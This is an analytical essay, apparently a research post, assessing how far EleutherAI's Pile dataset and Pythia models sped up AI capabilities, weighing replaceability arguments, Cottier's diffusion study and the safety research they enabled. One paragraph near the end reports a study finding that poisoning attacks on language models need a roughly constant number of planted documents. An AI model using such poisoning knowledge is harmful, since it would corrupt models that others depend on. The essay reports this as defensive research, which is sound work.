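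For their other sources, including the ones from the Pile, somebody else had already done the extraction and filtering. For the web pages, they trained the classifier with three parts of the Pile as examples of good writing and followed the filtering method EleutherAI had used for Pile-CC. The paper also links to a download tool by Leo Gao.

Public alternatives to the Pile existed in 2020, but they were less convenient. Google's C4 was similar in size, but developers had to process the raw data themselves, and its maintainers recommended renting a cluster of cloud computers for this. CC-100 was ready to download, but its English part was only about a third as large as the Pile. Both datasets consisted entirely of web pages.

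### "Acceleration of AI Timelines"

Gao and colleagues presented the Pile as a dataset for training general-purpose language models, not as a safety project, and described it as "yet another stepping stone" towards larger and more capable models. But they included a section called "Acceleration of AI Timelines", which is unusual for a dataset paper. There they explained the worry that AI may soon surpass people at all economically relevant tasks before anyone knows how to align it, and wrote, "we accept the reality that the Pile could potentially accelerate AI timelines".

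"The Pile: An 800GB Dataset of Diverse Text for Language Modeling" offered three "pragmatic responses" to people who would rather not speed up AI development. One was that competition, curiosity and cultural diversity make it extremely hard, if not impossible, to halt a technology. This may well be true, but a dataset can still make an unstoppable technology arrive sooner, and a delay is valuable to people worried about timelines.

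They argued more convincingly that alignment is an experimental problem, which people can solve only by building systems, testing them and learning from failures that they hoped would be survivable. This is at least a reason to want capable models available for study, but it would justify almost any capabilities work, and it doesn't explain why the tests need to happen sooner. Their remaining response was that powerful models must learn to read morally objectionable text without adopting its views. That is an argument against filtering the data and has little to do with timelines.

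Gao and colleagues also hoped that documenting the Pile thoroughly would encourage more careful alignment research. A year later, Black and colleagues argued that GPT-NeoX-20B would speed up capabilities only slightly, because the leading developers already had stronger models. Gao and colleagues had not made that claim about the Pile, and the same reasoning would not have applied to it, because a developer with a strong model still needs text to train the next one.

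### Whether it made models better

To test the dataset, Gao and colleagues trained three identical models with 1.3 billion weights, one on the Pile, one on CC-100 and one on unfiltered Common Crawl, using about 40 gigabytes of text for each. They measured how well each model predicted unseen text in bits per byte, where lower is better. On computer code, the Pile model scored 0.56, against 1.65 for CC-100 and 0.93 for unfiltered Common Crawl. On mathematics problems, the scores were 1.52, 3.18 and 2.62, in the same order.

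The Pile model had an advantage here because it had trained on the same kinds of text that the test used. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, the two models did about equally well, with the Pile model right 50.1% of the time and the CC-100 model 49.7%. So the experiment mostly showed that a model could learn code, law and medicine without getting worse at ordinary English.

The best outside evidence comes from BigScience, an open collaboration that compared the Pile with two sets of filtered web pages, C4 and OSCAR, while choosing data for its own large model. Its paper *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) reported that models trained on the Pile did best on new tasks without examples, with those trained on C4 a close second. BigScience's Pile model also beat EleutherAI's GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights, which was trained on the same text, so good data was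 clearly only part of what made a good model.

Black and colleagues found that GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B improved by 5 to 6 percentage points on average when given five worked examples of a task, while two comparable models from Meta gained less than 2. They suspected that the first two models improved more because of the Pile, which both were trained on, but did not test this.

The Pile probably raised capabilities moderately compared with the best public web data, and considerably more in technical subjects. Companies could collect technical text themselves, so the benefit they got from the Pile depended on how much of it they used and how far along they already were in collecting their own.

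### The developers that trained on it

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released Jurassic-1 in August 2021. Its largest version had 178 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-3, which put AI21 near the frontier at the time, at least in size. Black and colleagues report in a footnote that the model's developers privately confirmed training it on the Pile, without specifying whether they used all of it.

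The Microsoft and Nvidia model is the clearest case of a frontier developer using the Pile. With 530 billion weights, it was three times the size of GPT-3. The two companies took 11 of their 15 sources from the Pile, choosing those they judged highest in quality. These sources supplied about 47% of the text they collected, but made up about 61% of the training mix because the companies trained the model on some of them several times. The model narrowly set a new record on LAMBADA, scoring 76.6% against GPT-3's 76.2% when neither was given any examples. It did much better than GPT-3 on yes-or-no questions about a passage, scoring 78.2% against 60.5%. These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the data and how much from the extra size.

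Meta used part of the Pile to train OPT, its replica of GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists the eight of the Pile's 22 sources that Meta used, including web pages, patents, subtitles and mathematics problems. The researchers dropped others that seemed to make training unstable or that they considered unsuitable for other reasons. They found the Pile "particularly full of duplicate documents" and advised others to clean it further. OPT roughly matched GPT-3 two years after OpenAI described it, so in this case an existing capability spread to a rich company that was behind the leaders.

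Meta used much less of the Pile for LLaMA, the first of its widely used series of open models. According to *LLaMA* (2023), the company used the Books3 section. Together with older books from Project Gutenberg, it made up 4.5% of the training mix. LLaMA was a strong open model, but OpenAI released the considerably stronger GPT-4 a few weeks later.

That 4.5% may understate the Pile's influence, because a company could benefit from its mix of sources without downloading it. LLaMA's training data also included code, scientific papers and Stack Exchange, which Meta collected itself, and Meta wrote that it mostly reused the kinds of sources that other developers had used. EleutherAI says the Pile introduced the idea of training on code and ordinary language together. Other developers would surely have thought of adding code once they saw that GPT-3 could write some, but the Pile's published list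 of sources and exact proportions made this easier to copy.

Anthropic is the most important case today because it has become a frontier developer. Its spokesperson Jennifer Martinez confirmed in a statement to Proof News that the company had used the Pile in its assistant Claude (*Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI*). She did not specify which versions of Claude, or how much of the dataset. An early Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), also cites the Pile. Anthropic was then a start-up without data of its own, so it had more to gain from a free dataset than Microsoft did. Whether this counts against EleutherAI depends partly on whether it is good to have a company that worries about AI risk among the leading developers.

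Proof News also found that Apple, Bloomberg and Databricks had described training on the Pile in their own publications, without giving the share that each used. Apple's model was OpenELM, a small open model from 2024, and Bloomberg's was a model for finance. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) names Books3 as part of the Bloomberg model's training data. Salesforce confirmed that it had trained a model on the Pile for "academic and research purposes". It later released the model to the public, who downloaded it at least 86,000 times. A Chinese model, *YuLan* (2024), used a selection from Books3 and, like the other models here, was not a frontier model.

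### What open data let researchers check

Anyone could read the text that these companies were using, and the studies of memorisation and arithmetic in EleutherAI's models relied on that access. But when one of BigScience's models did worse than a smaller GPT-3 model from OpenAI, the team thought the data was the most likely reason but couldn't check, because OpenAI had kept its data private.

Disclosing only part of the training data helps researchers less. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measures how readily LLaMA models reproduce whole passages from books. The researchers could choose books that were in the training data, because Meta is publicly known to have trained the first three generations of LLaMA on Books3. For comparison, they wanted an out-of-copyright novel that was definitely not in the training data,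 but they didn't know enough about the rest of Meta's data to find one. They settled for a book published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting the data, and warned that even this might quote older text.

Gao and colleagues carried out the first audit of the Pile themselves. They looked for profanity and for words that tend to appear near mentions of a gender, religion or race, and found, for example, that "radical" often occurs near "Muslim". They also checked whether each source's authors had agreed to this kind of use. By their strict standard, authors had agreed for 12 of the 22 sources. For five, including Books3 and the YouTube subtitles, authors had not agreed and collecting the text broke the source site's terms. The *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) provides further documentation.

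Journalists could later examine the Pile's files because the dataset was public. Proof News identified 173,536 YouTube videos from more than 48,000 channels and built a search tool so creators could look for their own work. None of the creators its reporters spoke to had known their work was in the dataset.

This is valuable, but most of it concerns privacy, copyright and bias, and has little to do directly with whether people can control a very capable AI system. Some of the scientific uses also advance capabilities. EleutherAI mentions that the RWKV and Mamba teams used the Pile to compare their architectures, both alternatives to the transformer, with existing ones on equal terms. Such comparisons are good science, and they also help researchers find better architectures.

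### Books3

Court records on Books3, a collection of books in the Pile, show how quickly a company could start using the data. Shawn Presser, who co-wrote the Pile paper, had copied the books from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, and posted them online in 2020. Gao and colleagues included Books3 because long books help models keep track of long passages and tell coherent stories. They argued that this was fair use under American copyright law, partly because their project was non-commercial, a reason that companies selling products could hardly rely on.

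In January or February 2021, within about two months of the Pile's release, Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann downloaded 196,640 books from Books3, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). The court found that Anthropic could have bought books but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". In its *Order on Class Certification* (2025), the court noted that Books3 was conveniently packaged for mass download. But Presser had also posted it separately, so Mann may not have needed the Pile to get it. By the end of 2022, Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books, mostly from other pirate libraries, as reported in Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case*. Books3 gave the company an early start but was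 less than 3% of that total.

Authors sued several AI companies over the books. Plaintiffs also sued EleutherAI but dropped the case. The Pile went offline under pressure from rights holders, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*. Copies still circulate on file-sharing services, and companies that had already trained on it kept their models. The withdrawal mainly inconvenienced people who wanted to get the data legally, including academic researchers.

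### The Common Pile

EleutherAI and its partners released a replacement in June 2025, after two years of work. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it either out of copyright or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The text includes government documents, patents going back to 1782, court decisions, scientific papers, open-source code and almost 300,000 old books, more than Books3 had.

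The hardest part was "licence laundering", in which somebody reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. To avoid this, Kandpal and colleagues left out collections whose licence labels they didn't trust. For the Pile, Sid Black had written a script that used 495 search terms to find YouTube videos and downloaded their subtitles, although YouTube forbids automated access. For the Common Pile, the team instead hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original work under an open licence, and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos.

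They then trained two 7-billion-weight models, called Comma, on a filtered version of the text. The one trained on one trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training length, including the first LLaMA, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at coding and at knowledge tests such as MMLU, but did worse on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation. This may be because the Common Pile has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. The other Comma model, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2. In a smaller comparison of datasets, the filtered Common Pile did better than the original Pile on most tests, while FineWeb, a large set of carefully filtered web pages, did best overall. Developers who avoid unlicensed text therefore still lose some performance, though less than many people had assumed.

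EleutherAI said the project would let researchers study memorisation, bias and how models learn, and check whether test questions had leaked into the training data. It also argued that lawsuits had made companies much more secretive about their data without changing what they trained on. Biderman had told the Senate forum in 2023 that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to be more open but feared the legal consequences. EleutherAI also made an argument about safety. Some companies warn that their models can explain how to make weapons of mass destruction, and it said auditors should be able to check whether those companies removed such material from the training text. An open dataset lets researchers study what filtering can achieve, though it doesn't make companies disclose their own data.

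One reason EleutherAI gives for a shared dataset is that it lets people build on one another's work and avoid duplicating effort. That also speeds up capabilities research, which is what worries critics of spillover. The announcement does not revisit AI timelines, but frontier developers probably have little to gain from the Common Pile. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens, while Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion. The companies most likely to benefit are smaller ones that want to train a model without being sued.

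## Would others have built the same things anyway? A study of how GPT-3-like models spread

If the replaceability argument is right, the Pile did little to speed up the companies that trained on it, because they could have collected text themselves or waited for another public dataset. EleutherAI defended its models with a similar argument.

Conjecture, the company that Leahy and Black had left EleutherAI to run, attacked this reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It was replying to alignment researchers who had defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback by saying that others would have developed the method anyway. The piece does not mention EleutherAI, but its objections apply equally well to datasets and open models.

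### Conjecture's objections

Conjecture held that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI should regard faster public progress as obviously bad. Circumstances might still require it, but the case would have to be overwhelming, and Conjecture thought replaceability fell well short of that:

- Few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT the market put little pressure on them. An idea that seems obvious to one researcher may therefore go unused for a long time.
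- Progress compounds, so a small step taken early can bring dangerous AI much closer.
- If every alignment researcher excuses an acceleration because it is small, together they cause a large one.
- Money and prestige reward capabilities work far more than alignment work, so people easily find plausible excuses for it. A single group can also go ahead without anyone else's agreement.

Conjecture gave chain-of-thought prompting as its example of a neglected idea, saying that a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game built on a language model, knew the technique for a few years before most researchers did. That seems to conflict with Leahy's claim that EleutherAI discovered it first, unless the two groups overlapped. In the comments under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, one critic replied that step-by-step reasoning is what people naturally try when they want a model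 to do mathematics, and that it caught on once models were good enough to benefit. If so, the delay in its spread made almost no difference. Reasoning models have since shown how much the idea mattered, but not whether it would have helped the models of 2020 much.

### Whether small steps compound

Conjecture illustrated its point about compounding with a graph of two exponential curves, one of which starts slightly higher and reaches the level of "lethal" AI much sooner. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, objected in the comments that the supposedly small step was worth a third to a half of all the time left until catastrophe. He argued that if progress is exponential, compounding adds nothing, and the only question is how long everyone else would have taken to make the same step.

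The mathematics supports his claim. Suppose capabilities C grow in proportion to their current level, so that dC/dt = kC, and double every year. A release that raises C by 6% overnight does what the field would otherwise have done in log₂(1.06) ≈ 0.084 years, or about a month. The field then reaches every later level about a month early, including the dangerous one. The difference in capabilities with and without the release keeps growing, but the lead in time stays the same. The lead is constant whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached.

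Conjecture answered that the graph was only there to build intuition, and offered another example. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of extra investment today, and that investment grows at 20% a year, it will reach about $12.4 billion after ten years. But if all other investment in AI also grows at 20%, the extra money stays the same share of the total, and its growth does not move the date of dangerous AI any further.

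So compounding alone doesn't refute the replaceability argument. For a release to bring dangerous AI forward by more than the time it saved, it has to change something else, such as how many people enter the field or how much investors are willing to spend. Conjecture argued that chain-of-thought prompting did this by making models more impressive, which drew in money. That seems plausible for a technique that visibly improves a product, but much less so for an 825-gibibyte text dataset.

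The final date could also move forward by less than the time saved. Another commenter, who took a more relaxed view, noted that developing chips, training new researchers and building products also take time, so making AI look a year more advanced today might bring the final date forward by only half a year. The commenter also thought a year close to the danger is worth perhaps twice as much as a year now, because safety researchers will have better systems to study. The world would then lose one early year and gain half a later year worth double, so the gain would equal the loss.

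The only data in the discussion supported the opposite view. A contributor from AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological progress, described an unpublished comparison in which large advances did not seem to affect the rate of progress afterwards. If so, progress would not slow down later to make up for the lost time. The contributor called the work very preliminary and said the group had done no rigorous statistics.

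Even the commenter with the relaxed view thought faster progress had probably turned from good to bad around the time of GPT-3. Conjecture put the turning point at GPT-2, and EleutherAI released everything after both models.

A commenter in the same discussion tried to estimate the harm from safety work in general by multiplying three figures. People who work on existential safety might be 1% to 10% of all AI researchers. They might speed up capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on them directly. And a month of faster capabilities might do ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. The harm is then between 0.01 × 0.1 × 10, or 1% of the benefit, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 10, or 10%. The commenter said the real disagreement was over the second figure, since many safety researchers would put it much higher. It should certainly be higher for the Pile, which EleutherAI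 built to train general-purpose models. If the second figure is one, the harm rises to between 10% and 100% of the benefit.

Shah added that replaceability can never be a reason to advance capabilities. It can only show that the harm is small, so anyone who relies on it still needs a benefit that outweighs that harm.

### A study of nine models

All this depends on how long substitutes take to appear, which Ben Cottier studied for much of 2022. His study for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on AI policy among other subjects, is called *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* and covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier spent about 500 hours on it and consulted about 30 experts, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models and the rest on AI governance.

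He called a model GPT-3-like if it was trained to predict text, used all its weights on every word, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Seven of the nine models met this definition. The other two, GPT-NeoX-20B and the Chinese model PanGu-α, were clearly weaker than GPT-3.

Many of Cottier's figures are best guesses. He gives most of them with a 90% interval, a range he thought was 90% likely to contain the truth, and the top of the range is often about ten times the bottom. The intervals below are his. He also warned that he was generalising from a few cases in one field.

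DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. But among those openly trying to copy GPT-3, Meta was the first to succeed, with OPT, 23 months after the paper. Cottier later added that OPT was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall, so 23 months may underestimate how long it took to copy GPT-3.

Cottier was 85% confident that nobody had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model in those two years without the involvement of an AI company that had more than $10 million. This fits poorly with EleutherAI's argument that if volunteers could build such a model, just about anyone could. The volunteers had not built one, and neither had any university or small independent group on its own.

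### What held developers back

The main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was computing power, followed by skilled people. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts. Meta spent about $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) on OPT. Much of the saving came from newer chips. Nvidia's A100, which Meta used, could be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used. Newer chips would have made large models cheaper to copy even if no nonprofit had released anything.

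Skill and money could partly replace each other. Cottier thought that only the top three to seven laboratories could have copied GPT-3 by May 2022 with a total computing budget of about $2 million, but that four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it with about $10 million, because they could afford more mistakes. Sid Black gave a 40% to 50% chance that his GPT-NeoX team had the skill and lacked only the chips. Cottier suspected this was overconfident, but thought the team would have had a more than 20% chance of succeeding by February 2022 with enough computing power from the start.

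He also looked for things that sped developers up but weren't strictly necessary. The most important was publicity about GPT-3. Public interest took off seven or eight weeks after the paper, when early users began posting examples of the model writing code. The second was computing power that somebody else paid for, such as the chips CoreWeave lent to EleutherAI and a French government grant worth about $3.4 million for BLOOM, the model built by BigScience. The third was open software for training large models.

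Pretraining datasets were on neither list. Cottier did not consider them a significant bottleneck, because collecting text cost much less than computing power or skilled staff.

### What the leaders were missing

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data. In Cottier's view, they lacked the insight that a GPT-3-like model would be so useful and that making models bigger would improve them so predictably. His best guess was that GPT-3 sped up their work on scaling by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

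To get this figure, he first extended the earlier trend in the computing power used for training. GPT-3 arrived about 11 months early by that measure. He then shortened the estimate, partly because a former Google engineer told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. Geoffrey Irving, the senior author of the Gopher paper, told him that DeepMind had already begun to scale up its models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

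If this is right, EleutherAI was correct that the announcement of GPT-3 sped up the leading developers far more than any later release did. Cottier saw no significant effect on Google, DeepMind or OpenAI from anything published related to GPT-3 except that insight. A small exception is the GPT-J layer design, which Google used in PaLM.

This also shows the limits of replaceability. Several companies could have built GPT-3 in 2020, but Cottier thought that if OpenAI hadn't published, it would have taken another six months (range 1 to 18) for any of them to find out what it showed. Conjecture's point that obvious ideas can sit unused fits GPT-3 well but fits the Pile much less, because many people already knew that language models needed a lot of text.

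### Diffusion cascades

Open releases can do more together than any of them does alone. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade" that starts with a closed model only one developer has the knowledge and resources to make. Other groups publish things that help with parts of the job, such as training code, a dataset, a smaller model of the same design, or a paper on which settings worked. Each release saves the next group some effort, and eventually somebody builds an equivalent of the closed model without seeing its weights.

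Meta, for example, built OPT using OpenAI's published description of GPT-3, training code from Nvidia, part of the Pile, and its own chips and engineers. Keeping GPT-3's weights secret did not prevent this, but it meant Meta had to train its own model, which took extra time and cost millions.

Cottier scored the inputs to a cascade from 1 to 5 for how much they had sped up the spread of these models. He gave open software tools a 5, details accumulated across research papers a 4, and datasets and smaller models a 3 each. The most useful tools came from large companies. Nvidia published its Megatron-LM code in 2019, and EleutherAI, Meta, AI21 and BigScience all relied on it. Nvidia sells chips for training large models, so it had a commercial reason to make that training easier. EleutherAI published its own training code with GPT-NeoX-20B, but built it on tools from Nvidia and Microsoft.

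Cascades make it harder to apply the replaceability argument to one artifact at a time. Meta could have managed without any one of the Pile, Nvidia's code or the published settings, with only a short delay. If all three had been missing, the delay would have been much longer, though perhaps not as long as the three separate delays combined, because a large company can collect text and write code at the same time. This is the best version of Conjecture's worry that small accelerations add up.

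### What a free dataset saves

Cottier estimated that the raw text for GPT-3 cost $660,000 to produce ($270,000 to $1.3 million). A typical project's total computing bill was about 31 times as much (7 to 97 times), so a developer that gets the text for free saves the equivalent of about 3% of its computing bill (1% to 14%). Including salaries barely changes the result, since Cottier put them at about a sixteenth of the cost of computing.

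$660,000 is just over 1% of the $49 million that OpenAI spent but 11% of Meta's $6 million, so a free dataset matters more to a group that comes later and spends less. The $660,000 covers only unprocessed text. The Pile was already filtered and had many duplicates removed, which probably made it worth somewhat more.

One can convert the savings into time by assuming that a developer spends them on more computing power. On the trend that Cottier used, the computing power behind leading language models grew about sixfold a year before GPT-3. At that rate, the field's computing power would grow by 3% in about six days and by 11% in about three weeks. This rough conversion suggests that the money a free dataset saves is worth days or weeks of progress, not years.

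Cottier also estimated the time directly, by asking how much longer some projects took because a resource was missing, or how much sooner they finished because they had it:

| Resource | Project | Effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large enough public dataset, or code to process raw text | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks slower | 1 to 10 weeks |
| No open training code for such a model | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months slower | 1 to 6 months |
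| No open training code for such a model | OPT | 2 weeks slower | 1 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's published training settings | GPT-NeoX-20B | 1 month faster | 0 to 3 months |

EleutherAI had to build the Pile itself, so the Pile might have saved another group with similar resources roughly four weeks. There is little evidence for this estimate. Cottier knew that removing duplicates from the web pages had taken several days, and guessed that the whole job took at least ten times as long. For the published settings, he gives one month in one place and two weeks in another, which suggests that all these figures are imprecise.

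The difference between EleutherAI and Meta is more informative. Lack of code delayed EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, about four times as long as it delayed Meta, a large company with full-time engineers. Google, with its own code and more experience, would presumably have lost even less time. Cottier was 90% confident that leading developers gain no more than a month when someone publishes a model's training code a year or more after the model first appears.

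### From followers to the frontier

If the Pile saved Meta two weeks on OPT, then without it OPT would have come out in mid-May 2022 instead of early May. Two weeks is a generous estimate, since Cottier thought the Pile may have saved more than a week but wasn't sure it had saved any time. By then, DeepMind had had a better model for 17 months, and Google had announced PaLM in April. A two-week delay to a weaker model would not have slowed either company down.

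The time saved by several followers also can't be added together. If four companies each train a model two weeks sooner, the frontier does not advance by eight weeks, and it may not advance at all.

But speeding up followers could also speed up the frontier in other ways. Cottier lists the four most important things that diffusion affects: how soon the leading developer can build AI that transforms society, who leads, by how much, and how many developers have a realistic chance of getting there. The last three also affect the first, because a leader with rivals close behind has more reason to hurry. Saving two weeks would hardly be enough to create a rival. It might matter more to a new company that needs an early result to raise money, and Anthropic was a new company when it started using Books3.

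The line between followers and leaders is also less clear than Cottier's conclusion suggests. He counted Google, DeepMind and OpenAI as the top three, but he also judged Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model better than GPT-3. The two companies took most of the sources for its training text from the Pile. Cottier did not estimate how much time this saved. Both companies had the staff to collect the text themselves, as they did with their web pages, so it seems more likely that they saved a few weeks than many months.

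### Building a model is not the same as releasing it

By May 2022, other developers had built nine GPT-3-like models besides OPT. EleutherAI had been right that well-funded organisations would go ahead whether or not it released anything. But none of these developers had made their models' weights widely available. They sold access to their models or kept them private.

To show that releasing an open model made little difference, one has to show that someone else was about to publish a similar model, not just that someone else had built one. People usually miss this when they apply the replaceability argument to open models. Before 2022 there was little sign that anyone else was about to publish a model at GPT-3's scale, and Cottier expected the leading developers to become more secretive.

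BLOOM, a much larger model that anyone could download, came out in July 2022, about five months after GPT-NeoX-20B. If BLOOM and OPT would have come out on the same dates without EleutherAI, then EleutherAI brought free access to a large model forward by about five months at most. But Meta trained OPT partly on the Pile, and Biderman was a main contributor to both GPT-NeoX and BLOOM. Cottier saw all three projects as part of one push for openness, in reaction to the secrecy of the leading companies. Without GPT-NeoX, the other two might have been slower or less open, so EleutherAI could have brought access forward by more than five months.

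Cottier thought the published models would do little to improve the basic abilities that come from pretraining on more data with more computing power. He expected them mainly to help people find better prompts and ways to adapt a finished model. He guessed that OPT and BLOOM together would speed up progress on particular tasks by only half a month (zero to two months), partly because similar open models were already appearing and researchers could do much of the same work through a paid service.

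### Advice not to publish large datasets

Cottier wanted fewer developers to be able to build the most powerful AI, and he thought limiting access to computing power was the best way to achieve this. He also recommended that developers stop publishing large new datasets. He suggested that, if there was enough demand, they could offer "structured access", letting other people train models on the data without giving them a copy.

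This advice is surprising, because he had found that data was not a significant obstacle. He reasoned that data might become scarcer and more valuable, in which case it would help to already have a system for controlling it. He ranked publishing training data as more harmful than publishing models or software tools, and second only to publishing new methods, although he had rated tools as more important than datasets in the cascades he studied. He was tentative about all this. He thought the proposals were probably worth carrying out, but said the next step should be to think about them further.

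Structured access would also hinder research, since the audits of the Pile and the studies of memorisation required people to read the text. An owner could let approved researchers search it, but would then decide whom to approve.

### After 2022

Cottier did most of his research between April and August 2022 and took little account of later events. ChatGPT came out at the end of that November, and Meta released its first LLaMA models in early 2023. His cases therefore come from a time when few companies were trying to build such models and the public ones were still few enough to list.

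Some of his forecasts have held up. He thought it 70% likely that for the next five years at least one developer would stay within a year of the best language models and want to spread its own. Several Chinese companies now fit that description. But he also expected the leaders to stay more than two years ahead of everyone else, and open models are now much closer than that.

His cost figures are also hard to apply to current models. The $660,000 was for the raw text behind GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens. Alibaba used 120 times as many for Qwen3. Developers now spend far more on computing as well, so the ratio of data costs to computing costs could have risen or fallen.

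The shorter gap matters more for the argument about spillover. A follower that was 24 months behind in 2022 and saved two months was still 22 months behind, so the leaders could ignore it. Saving two months today would halve the gap for a follower that is four months behind.

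## Pythia and later models built for research

EleutherAI's next major release after GPT-NeoX-20B was a family of smaller models for studying how language models learn. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models, the largest with 12 billion weights. The researchers put consistency across the models ahead of getting the best performance from each one.

Within a year of Pythia's release, a software company had built a chatbot on it and capabilities researchers were using it to test new designs. That is more spillover than would be expected if spillover came mainly from the race to build larger models.

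### What a family of models makes possible

Researchers who have only a finished model can't see how training produced its behaviour. If it can recite somebody's private email, for example, they can't tell when it memorised the text or whether a larger model would have done so sooner. Comparing it with another developer's model rarely helps, because the two usually differ in data, design and training settings as well as size.

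Pythia keeps those other things nearly constant. It comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and each size has one version trained on the Pile and one trained on a copy with near-duplicates removed. All models trained on the same version of the Pile saw the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI saved each model at 154 points: before training, ten times during the first 512 steps (updates of the weights), and then every 1,000 steps. This produced 2,464 saved models, or "checkpoints". Researchers can also look up exactly which passages a model was trained on between any two of its checkpoints.

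Biderman and colleagues used this to test whether a model is more likely to memorise text that it reads late in training. Their test was much like Carlini's, with a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation. The memorised passages were spread evenly through training. Their number in each batch fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes random events that happen at a constant average rate. A developer therefore can't protect sensitive text by moving it to the beginning or end. Biderman and colleagues suggested putting it at the beginning anyway, so that the developer notices any memorisation before paying for the rest of the training.

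In another experiment, the Pythia researchers went back to a checkpoint with 7% of training left and repeated the remainder with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender stereotyping, and since nothing else had changed, the pronouns must have been responsible. The researchers also found that models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on facts and numbers that were common in the training text, but only after about 45% of training. Smaller models mostly didn't show this pattern.

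Like the work on GPT-J, this research is only groundwork for safety, but no earlier public model family could have supported it. Only two checkpoints were guaranteed for each model in Meta's OPT family, and eight for each BLOOM model.

### Safety research that used Pythia

Interpretability researchers often find that a single unit in a network responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what the unit represents. One explanation is that a model represents more concepts, or "features", than it has units, so it spreads each feature over many units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the features in the Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million weights. Three of the five authors listed EleutherAI as an affiliation.

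They recorded the list of numbers, x, that passes between a model's layers as it reads. Then they trained a second, much simpler network to rebuild x from a small number of features:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

In a sparse autoencoder, each row of M is a direction that stands for one feature, and c gives how strongly each feature is present (ReLU turns negative numbers into zero). Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once, so the network has to represent each word with only a few.

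Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the features meant anything by having another language model describe each one and then predict, from the description, where it would appear in new text. On average, the features scored well above the studied model's own units and the output of older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. One feature responded almost entirely to apostrophes, and removing it made the studied model less likely to predict the "s" that often follows.

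The method was later applied to larger models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites this work alongside two Anthropic papers on the same technique. The first appeared in October 2023. In the second, from May 2024, Anthropic extracted features from its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's parallel work suggests that the field would have had sparse autoencoders at about the same time without Pythia. Cunningham and colleagues also needed only finished models, so GPT-2 or a small GPT-Neo would probably have served nearly as well.

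*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that an attacker who plants malicious documents in a model's training text needs roughly the same number of them even as models and datasets grow, so the malicious documents can make up a smaller share of a larger dataset. The researchers trained and tested Pythia models for part of this work and thanked EleutherAI "for enabling this research". A substitute for Pythia would have been harder to find here, because studying how training data affects a model requires a training process that researchers can repeat and alter.

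### Pythia as a yardstick for new designs

Because a transformer compares each new word with all the earlier ones, a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. *Mamba* (2023) introduced a design that avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. In its simplest form, the summary h changes with each new word x according to

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

where gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the word itself. If gₜ is close to 0, the model ignores the word and keeps its summary. If it is close to 1, the new word replaces most of what was there.

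To show that Mamba worked, its inventors needed transformers to compare it with. They singled out Pythia and RWKV, a rival design by a member of EleutherAI's community. Both matched Mamba in training data, length of training and the way text was split into tokens. With 2.8 billion weights, Mamba averaged 63.3% on six standard tests, against 59.1% for the Pythia model of the same size and 61.7% for a Pythia model more than twice as large.

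Pythia saved the team from having to train those larger transformers and made the result easier to believe, but it contributed nothing to Mamba's design. The team also compared Mamba with OPT, GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Without Pythia, it would have had to rely on these models, which were less suitable because they differed from Mamba in more ways. For models up to about 1.3 billion weights, the team trained its own transformers, including one with the best recipe it knew. Mamba only matched that one, so the comparison with Pythia probably makes Mamba's design look better than it is.

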